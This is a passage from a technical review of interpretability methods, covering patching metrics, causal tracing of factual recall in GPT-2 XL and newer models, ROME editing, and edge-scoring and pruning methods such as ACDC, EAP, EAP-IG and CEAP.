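| Head importance scoring | KL divergence | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.789 |
| Head importance scoring | Task metric | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.836 |

On the greater-than task, ACDC does well with KL divergence but no better than guessing with the task metric. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC did better on docstring with the task metric, but in these figures it did slightly worse. Head importance scoring does slightly better with the task metrics on all three tasks. This may be partly because it ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effects, so a negative head can rank highly under either metric. The large gap on greater-than is therefore evidence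 more about combining a task metric with ACDC's removal rule than about the metric itself. All these scores also depend on the published circuits being correct, which Conmy and colleagues themselves doubt.

A search that only maximises a task metric can select circuits that score far higher than the full model. GPT-2's logit difference on one set of IOI prompts was 4.11, while some small circuits reached more than 15. Those circuits strongly favour the right name, but they don't reproduce GPT-2's behaviour.

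One fix is to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising the circuit's. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. In one run of an early version that maximised the metric, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as the search removed edges. When the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, removing a helpful edge brings the two closer, so the search discards an edge it would have kept if the circuit's value had been below. The result then depends on the order in which the search visits the edges. They also tried removing only edges that barely changed the logit difference in either direction, which should protect negative heads, but this did worse on IOI than the ordinary rule.

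Conmy et al., who introduced ACDC, conclude that KL divergence was the least flawed of the metrics they tried, while Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. The two recommendations are compatible because negative scores are handled differently in each setting. A person ranking heads can see that a score is negative and keep the head, whereas ACDC's rule deletes anything with a negative score.

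### Infinite KL divergence

KL divergence divides by the patched run's probability for each token, so it is infinite if that probability is exactly 0 for any token to which the clean run gives a nonzero probability. In theory the softmax never produces a 0, but in the common 32-bit format, exp(x) rounds to 0 once x falls below about −104.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher report this problem with Pythia-160M, a small language model, even in 64-bit arithmetic. They left KL divergence out of their main results, although their experiments with it supported the same conclusions. Computing log probabilities directly from the logits normally avoids the zeros. Analysts who instead drop the prompts with infinite values should check how many they dropped, because the remaining prompts may not be representative.

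### Discrete and overly sharp metrics

People usually care about accuracy in the end, but it is a poor metric for finding components. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −5 and three heads each add 2, denoising any one of them leaves the answer wrong, so all three score 0 on accuracy. If the analyst restores them one after another, the third raises the logit difference from −1 to +1, and the whole improvement in accuracy is attributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for exploration. They consider discrete metrics reasonable for confirmation, where the question is whether the circuit gets the answer right.

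A continuous metric can still exaggerate some effects, as probability does near 0.5. Zhang and Nanda found a more extreme case in a metric that Stolfo and colleagues devised for arithmetic. The metric averages two terms, one of which divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. If the corrupted probability is 0.001, a patch that raises it to 0.01 adds 4.5 to the score, and one that raises it to 0.1 adds 49.5. In log odds, the second patch has only about twice the effect of the first. With token replacement, where the corrupted probability is usually tiny, this metric produced an extremely pronounced peak in GPT-J's MLP layers. The peak reflects the small denominator more than how concentrated the computation is.

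### When metrics disagree

Computing another metric takes little extra computation once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest recording several for every patch. A metric can also use the model's internal activations instead of its output. For example, to find what controls a name mover head, one could measure how strongly it attends to the indirect object.

Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence when the metrics have different weaknesses. *Weight Patching* (2026), which looks for the components that make a model follow instructions, compares KL divergence with the similarity between an internal activation and a reference vector, and finds that both identify the same attention heads and neurons. Because KL divergence is computed from the model's final output and the similarity from an internal activation, this result is more reassuring than agreement between probability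 and log probability would be.

Disagreement often reveals what kind of effect a patch has:

| Pattern | Likely reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference changes, probability hardly does | Probability was already near 0 or 1 | Its value before patching |
| Probability of the right answer rises, logit difference doesn't | The patch raises both answers, or lowers other words | The log probability of each answer |
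| Logit difference rises, log probability of the right answer doesn't | The patch mainly weakens the wrong answer, perhaps by damaging the model | The result with a different wrong answer |
| KL divergence changes, logit difference doesn't | The patch acts on other tokens | Which tokens gained or lost most |
| Accuracy jumps, logit difference changes little | Many prompts were close to a tie | The spread of logit differences across prompts |

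In factual recall, for instance, the choice between probability and logit difference changes which word of the prompt appears most important.

Heimersheim and Nanda expect all metrics to agree on a finished circuit, but the docstring circuits of Conmy and colleagues show that metrics can disagree widely. For these circuits, a negative logit difference means that a wrong argument name scores higher than the correct one on average.

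| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The 34-edge circuit closely matches the published one, so it looks successful when judged by overlap with earlier work. Judged by logit difference, however, neither circuit performs the task. The 98-edge circuit does better on both metrics, but it is nearly three times as large, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of the search metric from that of size. If a small circuit passes under one metric and fails under another, the analyst can claim to have found important edges but not a circuit that performs the task.

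## A case re-examined: where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

One of the best-known findings from activation patching comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which argued that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls a fact in its middle MLP layers while it processes the last token of the subject. On this account, given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the MLPs at the end of "Space Needle" retrieve stored information about the landmark, and attention in higher layers copies "Seattle" to the end of the prompt. The evidence came from one combination of corruption, metric and patching unit, and later researchers changed each of these in turn.

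### The original experiment

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, giving the right word an average probability of 27.0%. Adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings lowered this to 8.5%, a drop of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations at one place at a time and measured how much the probability rose. They called this form of denoising causal tracing.

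| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

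At the last subject token, the MLPs contribute about four times as much as attention. But the MLP figure comes from restoring ten layers together. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues report that restoring a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored layers in groups of ten.

A further test, which did not need the groups, restored the residual stream at one layer while freezing the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs produced no such change. This suggests that the signal has to pass through the middle MLPs, although the test still uses noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect.

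Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the first word was decisive, and for "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" contributed little to recalling the company's headquarters. Meng and colleagues got similar results when they used other noise distributions and when they corrupted the token after the subject along with the subject itself. Noise at a third of the usual standard deviation left too small a gap to measure. They did not try replacing the subject with another one.

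### Replacing the subject

Zhang and Nanda made that change using their 145 pairs of equal-length prompts. In one pair, the answers are the cities where the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are located. In another, they are the developers of the Wii MotionPlus and the Chromebook Pixel. Zhang and Nanda used each prompt once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one, and restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token.

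Corrupting the prompts with noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but with token replacement the peak no longer stood out, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. GPT-2 large showed the same disparity. Both kinds of corruption used the same smaller set of prompts, so that set can't explain the disparity.

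Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off distribution, but the prompt pairs suggest two other possible reasons for the higher peak under noise. Replacing one landmark with another keeps the information that the subject is a landmark. Noise removes it, so restoring an MLP that supplies it would help only under noise. With replacement, the layers outside the window still process the Kinkakuji Temple and may supply "Kyoto", which the five restored layers have to outweigh. If either effect is large, the two corruption methods measure different things, and the higher peak isn't necessarily wrong.

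Zhang and Nanda are similarly cautious and do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. In their arithmetic experiments in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, which rules out a general tendency for noise to exaggerate peaks.

### Changing the metric

The claim is also about a specific token, the last one in the subject. To test this, Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs at every position, again five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. The table shows the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

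| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With the noise corruption that Meng and colleagues used, switching the metric from probability to logit difference is enough to make the middle tokens more important than the last subject token. Probability tends to magnify the largest effects when the right answer starts out very unlikely, which favours whichever token already has the most influence. Probability also gave the last subject token more weight than logit difference did in GPT-J.

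Replacement makes the middle layers stand out less, but it increases the relative weight of the last subject token under both metrics. Someone who changed only the corruption could therefore conclude that the original study was right about the token and wrong about the layers. However, the ratios don't isolate the token's importance in the middle layers, because they also include the first few layers, where patching has large effects in GPT-2 regardless of the task.

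### Restoring several layers at once

Sliding-window patching restores several adjacent layers at once, assigns their joint effect to the middle layer, and then moves the window up by one layer. With a window of five, the score for layer 16 comes from restoring MLPs 14 to 18 in a single run. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each of the five MLPs in a separate run and adding up the effects. If the layers contributed independently and the metric were linear, the sum would equal the joint effect.

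They didn't. Under noise and probability, the original combination, the peaks compared as follows:

| Layers in the window | Window's peak divided by the peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations for the larger effect of patching several layers together. When only MLP 14 is restored, MLPs 15 to 18 still compute from a partly corrupted residual stream and may write misleading information back into it. Restoring all five MLPs prevents this. Alternatively, the layers may work together, for example to give the right answer a large boost that no single layer can provide.

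Measuring effects in probability can produce a gap without either mechanism. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the corrupted logit difference is −3, and restoring each of five layers adds 1 to it. Restoring one layer raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.12, and five such gains add up to 0.36. Restoring all five together raises it to 0.88, a gain of 0.83, which is 2.3 times the sum. The softmax probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and Nanda typically found peaks at least 20% higher with windows across their combinations of metric, corruption and window size.

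Windows also make it harder to locate recall precisely. The ten-layer windows in the original study ran from four layers below the centre to five above it. If MLP 15 alone recalled every fact, all windows centred on layers 10 to 19 would include it, and the plot would show a broad plateau. A high score at layer 17 therefore reflects the combined effect of layers 13 to 22 and can't be attributed to layer 17 in particular.

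Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. Meng and colleagues found small single-layer effects before they widened the patch, and testing several layers together suits their hypothesis that information accumulates over a range of middle layers. The reruns do not overturn the finding that several clean MLP layers at the end of the subject can partly restore a fact when the subject's embeddings are noisy. The evidence that middle layers are special is weaker, since it depends heavily on the corruption method. The freezing experiment still supports a special role for those layers, but Zhang and Nanda did not repeat it using replacement as the corruption.

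### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues had a second line of evidence. They treated an MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table in which a vector k identifies the subject and a vector v holds what the model knows about it. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), writes a new fact with the update

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, and the update disturbs the other stored associations as little as possible in the least-squares sense. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This could naturally be taken as confirmation that the facts were where tracing had located them.

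Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J with windows of five layers, then edited each fact at several layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If editing works best where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers.

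The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layers 4 to 9 could still change facts stored in other layers.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so little variation remained for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing in this respect. The researchers added three editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editor had to make the model produce the right answer from a noised subject, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment.

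Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are ways to study different questions. Tracing shows where a forward pass carries information about a fact, but an edit at another layer may override that information. They still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Using successful edits to confirm a location has the same problem. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment training to find the best edit at a given location in a model. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be changed from one location, but the same may be true of many others.

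Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead uses gradients to choose layers, citing the weak link between tracing and editing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, a model that handles images and text. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. Tracing beat the last three layers by 4.1 points on one measure of generalisation, but by only 0.2 on the other.

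### Where newer models recall facts

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models, again using noise corruption and a probability metric. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention layers had the larger effect. The DeepSeek result adds little independent support, because that model has Qwen's architecture.

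A second test gave a different result from the first. When Choe and colleagues restored the Qwen models' activations but kept the early attention layers corrupted, recall barely dropped. They attribute this to the test, which they say doesn't suppress attention enough, so they instead set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero. The results again pointed to attention. But the first two tests would also give different results in an OR circuit, so redundancy could explain the difference. Zeroing the outputs doesn't settle this, because it also removes their constant part.

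The layer where tracing effects peak also depends on how the knowledge is expressed. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules in two Qwen models and Llama 3. Effects peak in earlier layers for rules written as formulas or descriptions, and in middle layers for particular instances of those rules. The study covers only MLPs, so it can't test the finding about attention in Qwen.

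*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds an early site at the last subject token in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. MLPs mainly carry this early site, while attention dominates a late site at the answer. The early peak is weaker than in left-to-right models.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether restoring such a layer locates a fact in one expert. They corrupted the input with noise, patched the final token of the prompt, and measured the logit difference. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, and one expert accounted for about half of that. In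 Mixtral, the best candidate expert did worse than other active experts in its layer, and only the pair chosen by the router stood out from comparable pairs. A successful patch of the whole layer would have looked much the same in both models.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, replaced noise with activations from a prompt about another subject and counted a patch as successful if the model still gave the right answer. For each fact, they first found the earliest layer after which the subject's representation could stay frozen without changing the answer. They then looked for earlier layers that the model could skip without changing the answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a search might find that the subject's embedding can go straight into layer 4 but not layer 5, with activations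 from a Bill Gates prompt in the skipped layers. The search would then look for the next possible jump from layer 4.

Across 2,000 facts per model, the subject's representation was complete after layer 4.6 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. The Llama figure is consistent with *Moir*, whose tracing of the same model peaks at layer 4. Agreement between different methods is better evidence for early recall in Llama than either result alone. Recall took about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, so no single layer was enough. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, since 79% of Qwen's paths skipped a layer but only 33% of Llama's did.

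Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains why tracing predicts editing so poorly, since an edit can work at any step the computation needs, even if the fact isn't stored there. When they let the search continue past its normal endpoint, they found a second, deeper path for about four-fifths of the facts. They acknowledge that the model may not use these later layers for recall in an ordinary run. The depth of the second path depends on the replacement value. In Llama, it ended at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received another subject's activations, and at layer 17.7 when they received the representation from the last layer on the path.

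## Scoring edges and setting the pruning threshold

Studies of factual recall usually end with a plot of effects by layer and token, but finding a circuit requires deciding whether to keep each edge, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges. The analyst can remove edges one at a time and measure the effect on the model's output, as ACDC does, or use gradients to estimate all the effects at once and keep the edges with the highest scores. In both cases, a threshold determines how many edges the circuit contains.

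### How ACDC prunes a graph

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to imitate the way researchers had searched for circuits by hand, working backwards from the output. The analyst supplies clean and corrupted prompts, a metric and a threshold τ. With KL divergence as the metric, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Start with a working circuit that contains all the edges.
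2. Go to the node closest to the output (at first, the logits) and pick one of its incoming edges.
3. Overwrite that edge with its corrupted activation, do the same for all the edges already removed, and run the clean prompts.
4. Measure how much the KL divergence from the full model has risen since the previous step. If the rise is less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
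5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to the next node, until none are left.

The test in step 4 is therefore

KL(full model, circuit without the edge) − KL(full model, circuit with the edge) < τ

Papers sometimes state this rule incorrectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which runs ACDC on five Pythia models, gives only the first term, as if the total divergence had to stay below τ. Under that rule, no circuit's divergence could exceed τ, but the paper's circuits have divergences 150 to 1,150 times as large as their thresholds, so the software almost certainly compared the rise in divergence with τ. In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues generalize the rule to any metric that should be low, but mistakenly subtract the new value from the old one. Applied literally, their version would remove every important edge.

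The threshold τ limits how much each edge removal can increase the divergence from the full model, but it doesn't limit the total increase, so a low τ doesn't guarantee that the final circuit stays close to the full model. ACDC's 34-edge docstring circuit used a threshold of 0.095, and its final divergence was about 13 times the threshold. The 258-edge circuit used a threshold of 0.005, and its final divergence was 66 times the threshold.

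Reporting results at only one threshold can also make a search look better than it is. Conmy and colleagues report in their abstract that ACDC kept 68 edges for the greater-than task, all of them in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. But their reconstruction of that circuit has 262 edges, so this run recovered only about a quarter of it. Over the whole range of thresholds, ACDC with the same metric did no better than guessing.

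### Why the visiting order matters

Suppose edges A and B carry the same signal, and the pruning threshold is 0.05. Removing either edge alone raises the KL divergence by 0.01, and removing both raises it by 0.5.

If ACDC visits A first, it removes A, because that worsens the score by only 0.01. It then keeps B, because removing B as well would worsen the score by another 0.49. If ACDC visits B first, it removes B and keeps A. The two runs return circuits that perform equally well but share neither edge. The same thing happens at any threshold between 0.01 and 0.49. With a lower threshold ACDC keeps both edges, and with a higher one it removes both.

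Conmy and colleagues treat the pruning order as a setting. They work from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so when two heads in the same layer are interchangeable, which one appears in the circuit is arbitrary too. They report that the order changed their results in one case, a task of continuing repeated text.

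An analyst can check for this by running the search again in a different order, but this takes a lot of compute because ACDC needs a new forward pass for each edge. A coarse search on IOI, which did not separate queries, keys and values, took Conmy and colleagues eight minutes on one GPU, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. Extracting the 75 circuits in the Pythia study took about 736 GPU-hours in total.

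### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids most of this cost by estimating what a patch would do instead of carrying it out. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it as a linear approximation. The gradient shows how fast the metric changes as an activation changes, so multiplying it by the size of the change gives an estimate of the effect:

denoising score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

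noising score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient in the clean run

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the components. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position this way is about 30,000 times faster than patching each one. The scores are also additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores.

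In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the noising version to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every edge and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. It recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, using a small fraction of the compute.

EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that suits ACDC best. In the clean run, the KL divergence from the clean output is 0, its minimum, so its gradient is also 0 and every edge gets a score of 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used task metrics such as the logit difference. Moving from ACDC to EAP often changes the metric as well as the search method, so differences between the resulting circuits could come from either change or both.

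### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient only describes the effect of small changes to an activation, but a patch can change the activation a lot. Nanda found that the gradient-based estimate works decently for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole residual stream.

The error can be large for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the weight on the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). If s is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, patching changes the weight by 0.995, from 0.9975 to 0.0025. The curve is nearly flat at both values of s, with a gradient of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. The resulting score is about a thirty-fourth of what it should be.

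This is a false negative, which Nanda considers the most harmful kind of error in exploratory work. An analyst can patch the top-scoring components properly and discard those that don't matter, but will never check a component that scored near zero. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways attribution patching fails that cause significant numbers of false negatives. They propose a correction for each and a way to bound the probability that some false negatives remain. Even uncorrected, attribution patching outperformed the other fast alternatives they tested.

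Syed and colleagues checked their attribution patching scores against real patches on the docstring task and found a weak match, with an R² of 0.27. From the best-fit line's slope of 0.531, they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't support that, because a weak correlation makes the line shallow even when both measures have the same spread. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, these values imply that the spreads are almost equal. Their better evidence comes from the largest outliers. As they moved these edges gradually from clean to corrupted activations, the effect levelled off, so the initial gradient did exaggerate it.

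### Averaging the gradient along the way

Integrated gradients reduce the error by measuring the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this to edges under the name EAP-IG. With m steps, the method runs the model on m blends of the two inputs and uses the average gradient:

EAP-IG score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · average gradient over the m blends

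In the attention example, the true value is 0.995. If s moves evenly from −6 to 6, one step gives the old estimate of 0.03, two steps give 1.51, three give 0.85 and five give 0.98. The paper's experiments follow a similar pattern. One step is the same as EAP, two steps produced an unfaithful circuit for greater-than, and more than two gave similar, highly faithful circuits on all three tasks tested. The paper uses five steps, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP.

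Other uses of integrated gradients typically take 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the exact integral. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that EAP-IG finds faithful circuits even though its scores still don't closely match the effects of real patches. This is possible because selecting a circuit requires only that the important edges rank above the cut-off. However, an individual edge's score shouldn't be read as a measurement of its effect.

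Wu and colleagues, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, object to the equal weight that EAP-IG gives each step. An activation may hardly move during some steps and jump during others, and a gradient matters only to the extent that the activation moves while it applies. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient accordingly, which gives a quantity known as conductance:

CEAP score = sum over steps of gradient at the step · change in the activation during the step

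For example, let the metric be a² + 0.8b², where a and b are the activations on two edges. Both go from 0 to 1 as the input x goes from 0 to 1, but a = x³ rises late and b = √x rises early. The table gives the exact scores, with infinitely many steps for EAP-IG and CEAP.

| Method | Score of edge a | Score of edge b |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient at the corrupted input | 0 | 0 |
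| Gradient at the clean input | 2 | 1.6 |
| EAP-IG | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| CEAP | 1 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG ranks the edges in the wrong order. For most of the path, a is close to 0, where its gradient is small, and these small gradients dominate the average. Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a sum of separate functions of this kind, conductance always ranks edges correctly, while integrated gradients can fail to. The proof doesn't cover a whole transformer, because later layers mix the contributions of earlier ones. A variant of EAP-IG that blends the activations instead of the inputs would score both edges correctly here.

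CEAP's circuits are about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but Wu and colleagues claim that CEAP's are more stable when the prompts change.

### From scores to a circuit

Once every edge has a score, the simplest rule is to keep the top n. This rule evaluates each edge separately, whereas ACDC tests an edge after earlier removals have taken effect. The interchangeable edges A and B each have an effect of 0.01 in the intact model, so accurate scores would put both near the bottom. A cut-off above 0.01 removes both and the circuit loses 0.5, but ACDC would have kept one of them. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges, which gave better results than EAP alone on the docstring task. If EAP has already discarded A and B, however, ACDC can't restore either.

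The top n edges may also fail to form a connected graph. If the list includes an edge from head 5.1 to head 8.2 but no edge into head 5.1, then head 5.1 receives only corrupted inputs and passes on no useful signal. If no edge leaves head 8.2, the signal stops there. A greedy rule can avoid such dead ends by growing the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge into a node already in the circuit. The version Wu and colleagues use fills the circuit to a target size and then prunes edges that have no parent or no child.

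Ranking edges by signed rather than absolute score can also change the circuit. Suppose three edges contribute +3, −2 and +1 to the logit difference, which is 2 in the full model. Keeping the two edges with the highest signed scores gives a logit difference of 4, while keeping the two with the largest absolute scores gives 1. Neither circuit matches the model exactly, but only the absolute rule keeps the edge that lowers the logit difference. In IOI, signed scores would exclude the negative name movers for this reason, as ACDC does when it maximises the logit difference.

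Methods that use absolute scores can still differ in when they take the absolute value. Wu and colleagues average over prompts first, while the version of head importance scoring that Conmy and colleagues tested takes the absolute value on each prompt and then averages. Suppose a head always favours whichever name comes first, and the right answer comes first in half the prompts. An edge from this head might score +1 on those prompts and −1 on the rest. The edge's overall score is then 0 if the analyst averages first and 1 if the analyst takes absolute values first.

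Replacing the mean with the median also changes what an edge's score measures. An edge that contributes 1 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. The median limits the influence of a few extreme prompts, but pruning by it can remove a part of the model that matters on a large minority of prompts.

Subnetwork probing gives each component a weight between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (clean) and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, with a penalty for every component it keeps. It then rounds each weight to 0 or 1. Adjusting the weights together lets it account for interactions between components, unlike top-n selection. The strength of the penalty replaces the pruning threshold.

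### How much the threshold matters

When nobody knows the right circuit in advance, researchers have to choose the threshold by trading off circuit size against faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes this choice in unusual detail. In its token-copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and should then predict the target. The researchers tried 11 thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001, discarded any threshold if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence, and picked one of the rest for each model.

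| Model | Edges in the graph | Threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 0.50 |

A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. At the same threshold, the circuit for Pythia-1.4B contains a much smaller share of the model's edges than the circuit for Pythia-160M, and it matches the full model less closely.

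Raising or lowering the threshold one step, a factor of about 2.5, changed circuit size by a factor of roughly two to three, so size is close to inversely proportional to the threshold in this range. If each model had a clearly separated set of important edges, circuit size should have stayed about the same over some range of thresholds, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

The paper's main conclusion, about whether circuits found with rare words also work for common ones, was much less sensitive to the threshold. Changing the threshold moved transfer efficiency, the measure of this, by at most 5.5 percentage points. A conclusion about transfer can therefore hold even when the circuit doubles in size, which would invalidate a claim such as "the model uses 2,000 edges for copying". The check covers only the neighbouring thresholds, so it doesn't show what would happen at 10 or 100 times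 the chosen value.

### Seven ways to score the same edges

Méloux and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the scoring method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they ran seven combinations of estimator, method of aggregating over prompts, and replacement value. The "clean-corrupted" estimator averages the gradient at only the two end points. Error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Overlap is each circuit's Jaccard index with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven.

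| Setting | Greater-than: edges | Error | Overlap | IOI: edges | Error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, corrupted | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, corrupted | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 6 | 0.69 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.182 |
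| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean by position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 6 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.182 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.071 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude from overlaps as low as 0.086 and 0.071 that the variants isolate "different artifacts" of noisy scores instead of converging on one circuit. These overlaps are between circuits with few edges. On IOI, circuits of six and nine edges share one, which gives 0.071. On greater-than, circuits of 10 and 28 edges share three, which gives 0.086. Because those two circuits differ so much in size, their overlap would be only 0.357 even if the larger one contained every edge of the smaller.

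The greater-than rows also show that the choice of aggregation caused most of the disagreement. Changing only the replacement value, from the mean to the corrupted activation, shrank the circuit from 28 edges to 16, all of them among the original 28. Also changing the aggregation, from sum to median, left 10 edges, only 3 of which were among the original 28.

A bigger problem is that the IOI circuits, which contain 3 to 12 edges, disagree with the model on 69–82% of prompts. If two circuits both reproduced the model's behaviour but shared only one edge, that would be good evidence that the behaviour doesn't determine a unique circuit. But circuits that fail to reproduce it can differ for many other reasons, including that each is a different fragment of the same larger circuit. These rows show only that the methods disagree about the few highest-ranked edges.

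The errors hardly depend on the edges. On each task, all five circuits tested with corrupted activations have the same error to within 0.01, although their edges differ greatly. On the third task, subject-verb agreement, for example, the five errors are 0.75 or 0.76. Two of the IOI settings found the same six edges, but one has an error of 0.69 and the other 0.82, presumably because the removed edges received different replacement values. These results suggest that a circuit with no edges might score about the same, but the table doesn't include one. Without that comparison, even the greater-than circuits, with errors of around 0.20, are weaker evidence than they first appear.

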